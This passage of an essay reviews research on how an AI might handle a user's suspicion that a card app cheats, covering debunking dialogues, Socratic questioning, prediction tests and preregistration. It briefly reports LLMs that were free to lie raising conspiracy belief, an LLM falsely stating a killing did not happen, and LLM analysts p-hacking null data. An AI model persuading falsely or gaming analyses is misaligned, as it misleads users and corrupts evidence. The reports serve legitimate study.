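The single-message version also had fewer people quit after starting, at 0.8%, compared with 5.1% for the full debunking dialogue and 2.4% for the unrelated one. The single message disagreed with people too, so if disagreement were the main reason for quitting, more of them should have quit that version. The length of the conversation may matter more. However, participants were paid to finish, so an annoyed card player who isn't being paid may be more likely to quit.

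An average fall in belief of 10 to 15 points can include some people who change their minds and many who don't move at all. In the first experiment, the researchers asked participants in the seven versions with evidence to explain their reactions. Of the 1,058 who did, 474 (45%) had given the same rating as before or a higher one. In the second experiment, 23% of those who began on the "true" side of the scale ended on the "false" side after a full dialogue.

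People who were persuaded mostly said that facts and logic had changed their minds. Belief also tended to fall more in dialogues where the AI relied more on evidence and credible sources, while building rapport made no apparent difference. This comparison between dialogues is only correlational, but it agrees with the experiment.

The effect also doesn't seem to depend on people having a special respect for machines. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to an AI and others that they were talking to an expert. Both groups were talking to GPT-4o, and belief fell by about the same amount in each. The disguise was only partly successful. Among those told they had an expert, 45% clearly described a human and 21% suspected an AI. Leaving out those who suspected an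 AI didn't change the result.

When Costello and his co-authors pooled three experiments, people with more trust in AI changed their minds more, but even those with fairly low trust moved about 11 points more than the control group. This suggests that an AI could still help correct the belief of a user who distrusts software in general.

Boissin and colleagues also studied false beliefs that weren't conspiracy theories, such as pseudoscientific claims. These fell by only 5 points, compared with 10 for conspiracy beliefs. It's unclear why they fell less, but the difference means we can't assume the card player's belief would respond as conspiracy beliefs do.

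Two other studies concern beliefs with strong ties to politics or prejudice. *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories* reports a substantial reduction among 1,224 American adults who endorsed such a theory. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of election fraud. A dialogue that addressed each person's own claim reduced confidence in it more than simply stating that the claim was incorrect. The dialogues did better because they contained more than a verdict like "The flips are random" in the card example.

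### When the AI has few facts

The card player's AI is like someone who tries to debunk a conspiracy theory before the investigation has finished. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, studied that situation after two shootings. They recruited 472 people with conspiratorial views about the attempt to assassinate Donald Trump in July 2024, and 1,042 with such views about the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Each experiment took place within days of the shooting, when the public knew little about the gunman, especially the one who shot at Trump.

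Participants read a list of 15 facts, had an unrelated conversation, or discussed the event with an LLM that tried to reduce their belief. That discussion lowered belief by about 7 points more than the unrelated conversation in both experiments, and by about 6 points more than the list. So tailoring helped even when few facts were available.

In the Trump conversations, the AI relied less on facts and argument than it did in dialogues about older conspiracy theories. It focused more on the limits of what anyone knew and the reliability of sources, and it asked more questions. One was "What kind of evidence would support or challenge your suspicions?", which would also be a good way to open a prediction test. The researchers did not assign these strategies at random, so their experiment can't show which ones lowered belief. The beliefs may also have been easier to change because they were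 only days old.

The AI in the Trump conversations could point out that a missing explanation is not evidence of a plot, whereas in the version of *Just the Facts* where the AI had to persuade without evidence, it was not allowed to reason about the theory at all. A fair reading of both studies is that an AI with few facts can still have some effect if it argues well about what is known, though probably less than one with plenty of evidence.

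Reducing belief in a plot did not necessarily increase trust in the official account. The Trump dialogue did not detectably increase that trust, perhaps because there was hardly an official account to trust. In the Kirk experiment, where officials had said more, trust rose by about 5 points compared with the unrelated conversation. The card player could likewise become less sure that the app cheats without becoming confident that it is fair, which would be reasonable for someone with no records.

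An AI that contradicts people can itself be wrong when it lacks facts. In 34 conversations in the Kirk experiment, the LLM incorrectly claimed that Kirk had not been murdered. An AI that assures the card player that the flips are fair could also be wrong, and the player would have no easy way to find out.

### What disagreement can offer the card player

Fear of backfire is a poor reason to ask people for predictions instead of telling them they are wrong. Contradicting people did not raise average belief in any of these debunking experiments, even when the AI offered no evidence. The main uncertainty is whether this holds for a private suspicion, which none of the experiments tested.

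A better reason is that specific evidence made the dialogues effective, and the AI has none about the app. Persuading the user would not settle whether the app is fair, because LLMs that are free to lie can raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026, *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*).

But the AI can still dispute the user's reasoning without judging whether the app is fair. It could reply: "On a fair app, about a quarter of players would lose five in a row at some point in their first twenty ties, so that evening is weaker evidence than it feels. I can't tell from here whether your app is fair." This reply is true whether or not the app is fair, gives the user an alternative explanation, and fits in one message.

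How much this should change the user's mind depends on how long they have been playing. The user in the earlier calculation starts at a 20% probability of cheating and reaches 57% by treating the remembered streak as five new losses. If they have played only twenty ties, the streak should triple the odds of cheating, so their estimate should fall from 57% to about 42%. If they have played ten sessions of that length, the streak is almost no evidence, and their estimate should fall to about 21%.

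Better reasoning about the old streak only corrects for giving it too much weight, so it can't lower either user's probability of cheating below the 20% they started with. Evidence from new flips can lower it further. If the user predicts a 30% win rate and then wins 20 of the next 40 ties, the probability falls from 20% to below 1%. If they win only 12, it rises to about 87%, and the AI has to revise its belief instead of the user.

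## Do questions change minds better than statements?

Socratic questioning lets the AI avoid making claims about the card app, but it is hard for the player. They have to say exactly what they believe, remember how they came to believe it, think of what might count against it, and lower their confidence if their reasons look weak, all without any new facts. That is a reason to doubt the method, since Costello and colleagues found that an AI lowered belief only about a third as much when it argued without evidence or reasoning. But their AI told people they were wrong rather than leaving the reasoning to them, as a questioner does.

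Street epistemology is a conversational form of the method. The website Street Epistemology (2025) describes it as respectful questioning that encourages people to reflect on the foundations of their beliefs. The questioner asks how someone arrived at a belief and whether that is a reliable way of finding out what is true. The philosopher Peter Boghossian popularised the approach in his 2014 book *A Manual for Creating Atheists*, so at least some practitioners have wanted to lead people to a particular conclusion. Support for it was anecdotal for a long time because paying people to hold hundreds of long conversations is expensive, but a chatbot can hold them cheaply.

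### A chatbot that only asks

In *Using an AI-powered “street epistemologist” chatbot and reflection tasks*, Meyer, Enders and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,036 American adults. Participants rated from 0 to 10 how much they agreed with each of seven conspiracy theories, including one that someone murdered the financier Jeffrey Epstein to cover up his network's crimes. For each person, the researchers picked a theory rated 6 or higher, and as close to 8 as possible, so that most people would have some doubts to explore. They excluded anyone who agreed with none of the theories.

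The researchers then randomly assigned believers to one of three tasks. Some chatted for about five minutes with "Chip", a chatbot running on GPT-4. Others wrote down their reservations about the theory, starting with the most important, and the rest wrote down their reasons for believing it. A separate group, a quarter of the participants, wrote down their reservations about an ordinary food claim instead, such as that spicy food is good for the metabolism. Everyone rated the same statement again immediately afterwards.

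Belief fell by a statistically significant amount in all four groups. The researchers' regression, which covers 1,236 people, implies roughly these falls for an average participant:

| Task | Subject | Approximate fall in belief (points out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Chatting with Chip | Conspiracy theory | 0.4 |
| Writing down reservations | Conspiracy theory | 0.7 |
| Writing down reasons for the belief | Conspiracy theory | 0.4 |
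| Writing down reservations | Food claim | 0.4 |

These effects are small. Individual changes had a standard deviation of about 2 points, so the chatbot's effect was about 0.2 standard deviations and the effect of writing down reservations was about 0.3. None of the differences between groups was statistically significant (the smallest p-value was .074). As far as this experiment can show, writing reservations in a text box worked at least as well as the chatbot.

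Belief fell by 0.4 points out of 10 with the chatbot, equivalent to 4 points out of 100. It fell by 11 to 15 points out of 100 in the standard debunking dialogues that Costello and colleagues ran. The comparison is rough because the two teams chose their participants and statements differently, but it doesn't support the idea that asking works better than telling.

Chip was instructed to ask one question at a time, stay neutral and never evaluate or praise an answer. It asked why the belief mattered to the person, where it came from, what reservations they had and how they would view contrary evidence. Participants had read that Chip would only ask questions, without stating facts or opinions. But Chip was also instructed to guide people gently towards contradictions in their beliefs, so some of its questions were leading.

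Two published conversations illustrate how little a question may achieve. Chip asked a participant who thought Epstein had been murdered how evidence for the official cause of death would affect that belief. The participant would accept "proof that couldn't be denied", a standard that hardly any evidence meets. Another participant believed that the government was keeping natural cures from the public. When Chip asked what might challenge this belief, they could think of nothing for the moment, and Chip went on to its next question. With the card player, an AI could stay on this question until the two of them agreed on a result that would count against the suspicion.

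### How much of the fall came from reflecting?

Nobody in the experiment rated a statement twice without a task in between, so its results could partly reflect regression to the mean. People selected for a high first rating tend to give a lower one later, just as people with an unusually low first rating tend to give a higher one, which can look like a backfire.

Suppose people rate a theory twice, with the same average (5 out of 10) and the same spread each time, and a correlation of 0.9 between their two ratings. Those who first answered 8 would average 5 + 0.9 × 3 = 7.7 the second time, without any treatment. That fall of 0.3 would account for most of the chatbot's apparent effect. These figures are only illustrative, but they show that even fairly steady answers could produce a result like this one.

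Belief fell about as much in the group that wrote down reasons for believing as it did after a conversation with Chip. This is further reason for suspicion, since one would expect making the case for a theory to strengthen belief in it, or at least not to weaken it. Meyer and colleagues suggest that people who try to justify a belief discover how little they know. That may be true, but regression to the mean would produce the same pattern.

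In *Just the Facts*, Costello and colleagues randomly assigned people to rate their belief either before or after setting out their evidence for it. Those who rated it first averaged 82.5 out of 100, and those who set out their evidence first averaged 80.5. The difference was not statistically significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a fall of 5 points to a rise of 1. Writing down one's reasons for a belief probably does very little by itself to change it.

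Even if reflection did lower belief, questions of this kind may make people less confident in whatever they are discussing. People's confidence in an ordinary statement about spicy food fell about as much as their confidence in a conspiracy theory. An honest method needs discernment, which means moving people towards true beliefs as well as away from false ones. If the card app really were cheating, the same questions might lead the player to give up a correct belief.

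### Who didn't move

Meyer and colleagues also measured people's general tendency to see conspiracies behind events by asking how much they agreed with statements such as "Much of our lives are being controlled by plots hatched in secret places." None of the tasks had a statistically significant effect on the most conspiracy-minded third of participants. The researchers warn that reflection might even strengthen belief in this group, though they did not establish that it does.

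The missing effect is weaker evidence than it may appear. Each task had only about 300 participants, so a third is about 100 people, which gives their average change a margin of error of about 0.4 points either way. An effect as small as the chatbot's could easily go undetected. The regression gives clearer evidence for the task of writing down reservations, where belief fell by about half a point less for each extra point on the five-point conspiracy scale. For Chip, the figure is 0.2, which could be due to chance.

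People who called it "extremely important" that their view was accurate didn't change significantly either, although someone who cares about accuracy should be the most willing to reconsider. Meyer and colleagues suspect that these people were reporting how sure they were of being right. A card player who insists they only want the truth may likewise be expressing certainty, so an AI shouldn't take this as a sign that questions will work.

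### Asking how instead of why

Another kind of question asks people to explain how something works. People overestimate how well they understand everyday objects such as toilets and combination locks, an error psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. They usually discover the error when they try to explain step by step how one of them works.

*Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding* (Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues, 2013) applied the idea to politics. In the first experiment, 198 Americans rated how well they understood six policies, such as a national flat tax, and then explained how two of them would work. Their average rating of their understanding fell from 3.82 to 3.45 out of 7. Among the 87 who had also stated their positions beforehand, the average distance from neutral fell from 1.41 to 1.28 on a scale from 0 to 3.

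The second experiment compared explaining how a policy works with listing reasons for one's position on it. Only explaining moderated people's positions, but the analysis included just 112 people and the difference between the tasks was right at the usual threshold for statistical significance. Fernbach and colleagues argued that people can base reasons on values or hearsay without knowing much about the policy, whereas trying to explain how it works exposes what they don't know. In a third experiment, people with strong views were less likely to donate a 20-cent bonus to a campaign group if they had explained the policy than if they had given reasons.

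Later researchers could not reproduce the moderation. Crawford and Ruscio (2021), in *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation*, repeated the second experiment twice, with 306 and 405 people, and the third once, with 343. Participants again felt they understood the policies less well after trying to explain them, but their positions were just as extreme as before. Walker, Zhang and Cheng (2024), in *Puncturing the Knowledge Illusion Does Not Reduce Policy and Political Extremism*, studied 5,139 people in Hong Kong and found that those who had explained a policy held more extreme positions.

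The newer samples are much larger, so the safest conclusion is that explaining makes people notice their ignorance but usually doesn't change their opinion. An AI could ask the card player how the app would choose which ties to rig, and the player might admit to having no idea. They could still reasonably suspect the app. The players who caught the cheat at Absolute Poker didn't need to know how the account saw its opponents' cards to notice that it was playing as if it could.

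Crawford and Ruscio did reproduce one older finding, that people who justify a belief come to hold it more strongly. An AI that opens by asking, "What makes you think it's rigged?" could therefore strengthen the player's belief, since the player would probably answer with a list of bad evenings. Meyer and colleagues' participants didn't become more convinced after listing their reasons, but regression to the mean could have hidden a small increase. Asking what makes the player less than certain seems a better opening. Of the written tasks, that one was also followed by the largest fall in belief, although the difference might be due to chance.

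### Questions in therapy

Cognitive therapists have used Socratic questioning for decades, often in situations that resemble the card player's more closely than a political survey does. A depressed patient may be convinced that their colleagues despise them. The therapist hasn't met the colleagues, so they ask the patient what the evidence is and whether it could have another explanation, rather than contradicting the belief.

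*Therapist use of Socratic questioning predicts session-to-session symptom change in cognitive therapy for depression* (Braun, Strunk and colleagues, 2015) studied 55 adults during a 16-week course of treatment. Observers rated how much Socratic questioning the therapist used in each of the first three sessions. When a session contained one standard deviation more questioning than usual for that patient, the patient's score on a 63-point depression questionnaire was about 1.5 points lower at the next session.

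Comparing each patient's sessions with one another rules out some explanations based on differences between patients, such as therapists asking more questions of those who were easier to treat. The link also remained after the researchers accounted for how well patient and therapist were getting along. But the researchers did not assign the amount of questioning at random, and a therapist may find it easier to ask searching questions in a week when the patient is already improving.

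The outcome was also relief from depression, which doesn't show that patients' beliefs became more accurate. A patient could feel better after deciding that their colleagues like them, whether or not they do. Similarly, the card player might be less angry after a good conversation but have no better idea of whether the app is fair.

### When the questioner knows the answer

The best recent evidence in favour of questions comes from teaching. In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) had 400 adults practise turning word problems about fences into equations. In one problem, a dog daycare has 500 feet of fencing for a rectangular yard with a 10-foot gate that needs no fence. After each attempt, participants received the correct equation alone, the equation with a standard explanation, that explanation plus an LLM's account of any error they made, or a conversation with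 a Socratic LLM tutor.

One participant left out a whole side of the yard because it had a gate. The tutor first asked for the perimeter of a yard with no gate, then how the gate changed the amount of fencing, and finally whether the gate took up the entire side. The participant then wrote the right equation. Participants in the Socratic group made 206 errors, and the tutor led them to the correct answer after 131 of these (64%).

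On harder versions of the practised problems, the Socratic group scored 54%, compared with 48% for the standard explanation, 42% for the personalised one and 41% for the correct answer alone. The Socratic group outscored the two explanation groups combined by 0.24 standard deviations (p = .048), although the researchers had predicted no benefit. Participants also found the tutoring less frustrating and more interesting than explanations, whereas the researchers had expected them to find it more burdensome.

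The gain did not extend to two test questions that went beyond the practised skills. Tutoring took 13.3 minutes on average, versus about 7 for each other method, and the tutored group got extra attempts at each problem. Asher and colleagues acknowledge that the other groups might have done as well if they had spent the same time on more practice.

People also have to be willing to answer. Asher and colleagues cite a two-year trial of Khanmigo, an AI tutor, in 18 middle schools. Students could use it whenever they liked, but did so in only 17% of the sessions in which they made errors. A frustrated card player, who has no lesson to finish, may be even less willing to answer a series of questions.

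Questions can also help people spot bad arguments. In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me* (2023), Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues asked 204 people to judge whether statements about divisive social issues were logically valid. Some saw an AI's explanation of what was right or wrong with the reasoning, some saw the same point as a question, and others got no feedback. For the card player, such a question might be, "If you lost five ties in a row, does it follow that someone arranged it?" People who saw questions recognised the flawed statements better than either of the other groups.

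In both experiments, the AI had the correct answer before it asked anything. Asher and colleagues gave their tutor the right equation, and Danry and colleagues used a system that was always correct. A tutor with the answer can work backwards from it to choose a useful question, check every reply, and stop when the student reaches it. If the tutor asks a misleading question, the student's next equation will probably show the problem.

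An AI questioning the card player's suspicion has no such check. It doesn't know whether the app is cheating, so it can't tell whether a reply has brought the user closer to the truth. If it treats the user's falling confidence in the suspicion as progress, it will keep asking questions until the user gives the suspicion up, even if the app is rigged.

Some questions behind the suspicion have known answers, though, and the AI can tutor the user on those. It might ask, "If 100 people each played twenty ties on a fair app, how many would lose five in a row at some point?" The user might guess three or four. The answer is about 25, and the AI can work through the arithmetic or simulate some flips with the user to show why. Working out the answer may make more of an impression than reading it, but stating the figure in a single message would take far less time.

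There are other questions that only the user can answer, such as whether they kept count on the evenings when they won. The AI can ask these questions without steering the user, as long as it is prepared to hear that they did keep count and still won only 30% of the time.

Without such a record, the most useful question is how many of the next 40 ties the user expects to win, because the user can then check the prediction.

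## Does predicting first change how people take the evidence?

Suppose the card player predicts 12 wins in the next 40 ties and then wins 20. Just keeping count would also have shown 20 wins, so the AI needs a reason to ask for a prediction first. One reason is that 20 wins are much stronger evidence against the predicted win rate of 30% than against a vague suspicion of bias.

The other possible effects of predicting first are psychological. Someone who has written down a prediction of 12 can't easily believe later that they expected 18. A clear miss should also surprise them, which may make them pay more attention to the result and remember it better. Psychologists have tested both ideas, though mostly with trivia questions and school science rather than suspicions.

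### How expectations shift in hindsight

Hindsight bias is the tendency to believe, after learning an outcome, that one would have expected it. *Learning From Surprise* (Munnich and Ranney, 2019) describes an experiment about road deaths in the United States. Participants learned that there had been 145 deaths per million residents in 2005 and estimated the rate for 2010. The median estimate was 190, and 79% of participants thought the rate had risen. It had fallen to 106. Typically, people who had made an estimate were "very surprised" by the true figure, while people who saw it without estimating were only "slightly surprised".

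Brod, Greve and colleagues (2022), in *Explicitly predicting outcomes enhances learning of expectancy-violating information*, measured how far expectations shift after people see the answer. They asked 23 school students questions such as how many out of ten animal species are insects. For half the questions, the students predicted the answer before seeing it. For the other half, they saw the answer first and then said what they would have predicted. Their real predictions were off by 2.36 on average, while the predictions they gave after seeing the answer were off by 1.63.

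If the card player's expectation shifted by the same proportion, it would rise from 12 wins to about 14.5 once they had seen the result. Twenty wins would then favour fairness over the player's claim by only about 5 to 1, instead of 33 to 1. A small shift in memory can therefore make the evidence much weaker, though trivia questions may be a poor guide to suspicions.

Thinking carefully after learning the answer only partly substitutes for predicting first. In an experiment by Arkes and colleagues that Munnich and Ranney recount, neuropsychologists were told which of three diagnoses was supposedly correct, then estimated how likely they would have thought each one was beforehand. Giving a reason for every diagnosis reduced their hindsight bias, but two of the three groups still favoured the diagnosis they had been told was correct.

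The same problem arises with beliefs about oneself. For the doctoral dissertation *Pre-commitment and Updating Beliefs* (2019), Charles Ebersole had people predict their score on a hard anagram task, either before or after doing it. Those who predicted beforehand were less accurate and changed their opinion of their verbal ability more. The effect was strongest among people who tested their predictions directly, as the card player would. The amount of change was also related to how valid people thought the task was, so a player who considers the test unfair may ignore the result.

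In Ebersole's last experiment, people evaluated new scientific studies. When they committed to an evaluation before knowing the results, their prior beliefs no longer predicted how they rated the evidence, and they changed their minds more. This supports having the AI and the player agree, before the first flip, on what the test can show.

It is less certain whether people show hindsight bias about their own theories. Many scientists register their predictions before collecting data, partly to protect themselves against this bias. In an essay on this practice, Rubin quotes Blank and colleagues (2026), who object that the need for such protection "has been taken for granted". The card player's suspicion is more like a scientist's theory than a guess about insects, so the bias might be smaller than in the trivia experiment. But writing down a number takes only a few seconds, so the AI can suggest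 it without strong evidence of the bias.

### Predictions about political facts

The study closest to a prediction test is *The Effect of Prediction Error on Belief Update Across the Political Spectrum* (Vlasceanu, Morais and Coman, 2021). Its first experiment had 704 participants, and its second repeated the first with 1,073 people matched to the American census. *Psychologists have found that triggering large prediction errors helps to change false beliefs* (Dolan, 2021) describes the procedure. Participants rated how accurate they thought 36 statements were, some on neutral topics such as shark attacks and others on divisive ones such as gun control and abortion. One group then predicted the evidence related to the statements and immediately saw the correct answers. The other group saw the evidence without predicting it. Everyone then rated the statements again.

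One example is the statement that the American justice system is fair to racial minorities. People would first predict how many times more likely an African American is than a white American to go to prison for a similar crime. The answer given is five times, so someone who guessed "twice" should change their mind more than someone who guessed "four times".

The larger the prediction error, which is the gap between the prediction and the answer, the more people revised their beliefs, and the relationship was linear. People who made large errors revised their beliefs more than people who had only seen the evidence. This was true of Democrats and Republicans, and of Democratic, Republican and neutral beliefs.

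People who made small errors revised their beliefs less. Vlasceanu and her co-authors report an advantage over not predicting for large errors, so people who make small errors may learn no more than if they had just seen the evidence. That would be reasonable, because someone who was almost right has little to correct. If the card player suspects a win rate of 45%, they will predict 18 wins in 40 ties. Twenty wins would be only two more than predicted and would favour fairness by just 1.2 to 1. Forty ties are therefore a much better test of a large suspected bias than of a slight one.

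Comparing people who made large errors with everyone who only saw the evidence could also exaggerate the benefit of predicting. Researchers can randomly assign people to predict, but not to be badly wrong. People who make large errors probably know less about the topic, so they would learn more from the evidence even if they hadn't predicted anything.

Revising a belief may also change little else. Goldwert and Vlasceanu, in *Changes in Political Beliefs*, recommend using large prediction errors to make people revise their beliefs more rationally. But they also describe research in which people stopped believing false statements by Donald Trump without thinking less of him. The card player might likewise accept that the flips are fair but still distrust the company.

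### What surprise adds

A person's pupils widen briefly when something surprises them. Theobald and Brod (2021), in *Tackling Scientific Misconceptions*, used this response to study how children correct the common mistake of thinking that a heavy ball displaces more water than a light one of the same size. Only size matters when both balls are fully under water.

The researchers tested 94 children aged six to nine at a German natural history museum. In each round of a computer task, the children saw two balls and learned which one displaced more water. Half of the children predicted the answer before seeing it, and the others saw the answer and then said what they would have predicted. The table gives the results for the 80 children in the main analysis.

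| Test | Predicted first | Saw the answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Questions where weight misleads, before the task | 33% correct | 36% correct |
| The same kind of question, after the task | 97% correct | 87% correct |
| New problems with cubes and water levels | 86% correct | 74% correct |

The difference on the new problems was 0.56 standard deviations, a moderate effect. But on the original questions, the children who saw the answer first improved by 51 percentage points, about four fifths of the 64-point improvement among those who predicted, so most of the improvement came from the evidence.

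The children's pupils widened more for unexpected answers than for expected ones, but only if they had predicted first. When a child's pupils widened more than usual after a mistake, the child was more likely to get the next question of that kind right. This link is based on only 34 children, who made fewer than four relevant mistakes each on average. Theobald and Brod also acknowledge that some other effect of predicting might have caused both the surprise and the learning. Colantonio, Bascandziev and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Learning*, mention the possibility that predicting makes learners reflect on their own thinking.

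In an earlier experiment, reported in *Being proven wrong elicits learning in children* (Brod, Breitwieser and colleagues, 2020), 51 children, nearly all aged nine to eleven, judged which of two European countries had more people. Their pupils again showed surprise only after wrong predictions, but the children learned no more by predicting than by seeing the answer first. Either way, they afterwards placed each country about one position closer to its true rank.

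The same children also tried to remember football results. They recalled 32% of the scores after predicting them and 33% after seeing the score and then saying what they would have predicted. Both were better than the 27% they recalled after comparing the sizes of the teams' logos. After predicting, they remembered 38% of the scores that fitted their expectations but 21% of those that didn't. Children who knew more about football had more trouble remembering unexpected scores, presumably because their knowledge interfered.

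The researchers also measured the children's inhibitory control, the ability to suppress an automatic response, by having them press a button on the opposite side of the screen from a flower. Children who did this well had less trouble remembering scores they had predicted wrongly (a correlation of 0.40). Adults generally have better inhibitory control than children. An adult who is angry about losing may still find it hard to set aside an old belief, but none of these experiments tested people in that state.

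The trivia experiments by Brod, Greve and colleagues are more encouraging. When students predicted first, they best remembered answers that were either close to their prediction or far from it. When they saw the answer first, they remembered it less well the more unexpected it was. The same U-shaped pattern appeared in a second experiment, in which 28 university students predicted every answer, and it was stronger for predictions made with more confidence. A card player who is certain of winning only 12 times may therefore be especially likely to remember winning 20. In the first experiment, predicting helped students remember the most surprising answers, but it didn't significantly improve memory averaged over all the questions.

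*Knowledge acquisition is governed by striatal prediction errors* also links larger errors to better learning. Its measure of memory updating combined whether people learned the correct answer with how confident they were in it. The measure rose from 18.5% with no prediction error to 80% with the most negative error.

These benefits may fade. Munnich and Ranney describe a study in which 95 eighth-grade students estimated eight statistics over four days and then saw the true values. The more a value surprised them, the better they remembered it eight days later, but after 12 weeks surprise no longer predicted memory. Theobald and Brod tested children only immediately after the task. Unlike these students, the card player has a written record of the prediction and the result to look at after the next bad evening.

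### People who revise less

Sinclair, Stanley and Seli (2020), in *Closed-minded cognition*, found that people who scored higher on right-wing authoritarianism revised their beliefs less when their predictions were wrong. Right-wing authoritarianism is a preference for obedience to established authority and traditional norms. It differs from party membership, so this finding is compatible with Vlasceanu's, in which Democrats and Republicans had similar results.

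*Computational mechanisms of belief updating in relation to psychotic-like experiences* is more relevant to the card player. It studied people who had mild psychotic symptoms, such as odd or suspicious thoughts, but no diagnosed illness. Those with more of these symptoms made less accurate predictions, revised them less after errors, and tended to stick with an established belief. If this extends to suspicions about apps, a prediction test may be least effective for people with the most entrenched suspicions. But the link is only a correlation, and an AI can't use it to determine how a particular user will react.

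### Letting people fall for an illusion first

Another approach gives people direct experience of being wrong. A causal illusion is the impression that one thing causes another when the two merely coincide. *Implementation and Assessment of an Intervention to Debias Adolescents against Causal Illusions* (Barberia, Blanco and colleagues, 2013) describes an 80-minute workshop that deliberately created one in teenagers. The researchers gave them a small piece of ordinary ferrite, a magnetic material, and said that it improved physical and mental performance. The teenagers wore it on their wrists while solving mazes and other puzzles, but never tried the puzzles without it, so they couldn't tell whether it helped. The researchers then explained the trick and taught them to compare what happens with and without a supposed cause.

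The researchers randomly assigned the students to take a test before or after the workshop, and analysed results from 60 of them. In the test, students decided which fictitious patients should get a drug, saw who recovered, and judged whether the drug worked. One drug was useless, because patients were equally likely to recover without it, and another helped. Students who had done the workshop were less likely to think the useless drug worked. *A large-scale study and six-month follow-up of an intervention* reports that both groups judged the effective drug accurately. The workshop therefore seems to have improved students' discernment rather than making them sceptical of everything.

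The trained students also gave the drug to fewer patients, so they saw more of what happened without it. The card player's equivalent is counting every tie, including those on good evenings.

Barberia, Tubau and colleagues (2018), in *A short educational intervention diminishes causal illusions and specific paranormal beliefs*, adapted the workshop for psychology undergraduates. They tested 47 students after the training and 59 before it. Students first took a fake personality test, and all received the same description, presented as an individual result. They then tried to work out the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6 by proposing other sets of three. People typically guess that the numbers go up by two and propose sets that fit this guess, such as 8, 10, 12. The rule is only that the numbers increase, which students could discover by proposing a set that breaks their guess, such as 1, 2,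 3.

After hearing an explanation of both tricks, students believed less in precognition than untrained students did, and they rated a useless drug as less effective. In the drug test, 75% of patients recovered whether or not they took the drug. The test didn't include an effective drug, so the result could reflect general scepticism as well as better judgement.

*Illusions of causality*, a review by members of the same research group, explains why the group fools people before teaching them about bias. People easily see biases in others but not in themselves, so a lesson about bias may not seem to apply to them until they have made the mistake themselves. This is plausible, but the two experiments compared a complete workshop with no workshop, so they can't separate the effect of the trick from the effect of the teaching.

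An AI shouldn't trick its users, and a prediction test doesn't require it to. If the app is fair, a player who expects 12 wins will probably be wrong. The comparison is limited, though, because *Individual differences in the evolution of causal illusions* describes the training as protection against new causal illusions. The students had no prior opinion about the fictitious drugs they judged, whereas the card player has held the suspicion for some time and cares about it.

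Therapists who treat problem gambling work with beliefs that people do care about. They may ask a gambler to think aloud while playing, pick out thoughts such as "I'm due a win", and explain that earlier results don't affect the next one. But these beliefs usually make gamblers too confident of winning, while the card player thinks someone is making them lose. The therapy also tends to include other help, such as ways to resist urges, and mainly aims to reduce gambling. Its success therefore can't show how much a failed prediction would change the card player's mind.

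### Evidence the AI doesn't have

Participants in these prediction experiments had little reason to doubt the correct answers the researchers supplied or to suspect that somebody was working against them. The card player, however, would have to accept results produced by the app they distrust. Surprise could then undermine the test, since a player who expected to lose and suddenly wins half the time may wonder why.

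The better argument for a prediction test is that it would produce specific evidence, whether or not the results surprise anyone. The *Just the Facts* experiments found that debunking dialogues work mainly by giving people such evidence. The training in *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* could draw on facts about elections that were already public, but nobody has collected any facts about this player's ties.

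A prediction test that records forty ties provides evidence about this player and this app, which a general explanation of randomness can't do. The player also doesn't have to trust the AI's word, because they saw the flips and wrote down the results themselves. And since the AI doesn't choose the outcomes, it can't pick only those that support its opinion, as it could with published facts.

This argument applies to keeping count even without a prediction. If the water experiment is any guide, most of the change would come from seeing the results, and the prediction would add less. But the prediction also makes the results easier to interpret, because the AI and the player know in advance which claim they are testing.

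If the player doesn't want to name a number, the AI can still suggest keeping count and make its own prediction. On a fair app, a player wins between 14 and 26 of 40 ties about 96% of the time.

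## How is a suspicion turned into a fair test?

The player and the AI could count forty ties together and still disagree about what the count meant. To avoid that, they have to agree on everything except the outcome before the first flip. The procedure has six steps:

1. The AI restates the suspicion until the player accepts the wording. "This app hates me" might become "The app makes me lose more coin flips than chance would, in every kind of match." If the player says it only happens in ranked matches, they need a different test.
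2. The AI asks what the suspicion predicts that chance doesn't. "I'll lose a lot" is no use, because everyone loses about half of all fair flips. "I'll win about 30%" can turn out wrong.
3. They settle the rules: which ties count, which one comes first, what to do if the connection drops, how many flips they need, and what result would change each side's mind.
4. The player writes down the prediction, the rules and the date, and the AI adds its own prediction.
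5. The player records every flip as soon as it happens.
6. They score the record by the agreed rules, even if one of them has since thought of better ones.

The rules have to come first because people easily find patterns in results they have already seen. An analyst whose drug trial found nothing can keep dividing the patients by age and sex until some group seems to benefit. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in AI analysts. The researchers gave eleven LLMs data from simulated experiments in which a treatment had no effect, and let each model revise its analysis over ten rounds after seeing the results. The models reported an effect in 11.1% of experiments, although a sound method would do so in only 5%. When the researchers made the models commit to an analysis of each batch of data before seeing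 it, the rate fell to 6.8%.

The card player could make the same mistake without meaning to cheat, for example by deciding after a bad evening that only ranked matches should count. Committing in advance prevents this only if the data don't exist yet, as *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) points out. Last month's ties can't count, even if the player finds a complete log of them, because the player already has some idea of how they went.

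### Predictions that come true anyway

If the player chooses the prediction, they might predict another streak: "I'll lose five in a row at some point in the next fifty ties." If the app gives them a 30% chance of winning each tie, the prediction has a 97% chance of coming true. But it also has a 55% chance of coming true on a fair app, so a streak would multiply the odds that the app is rigged this way by less than 1.8.

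People often choose tests that their belief is likely to pass. *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (Wason, 1960) introduced the number puzzle that Barberia and colleagues used in their training. Twenty-nine psychology students had to find the rule behind the numbers 2, 4, 6 by trying other sets of numbers and writing down a reason for each. Only six found the rule (any increasing numbers) without first announcing a wrong one. They had tried eight sets on average, including many that conflicted with their own ideas. The 22 whose first answer was wrong had tried fewer than four on average, and most of those fitted what they already believed. More than half the time, students who heard that their rule was wrong still tried another set that fitted it.

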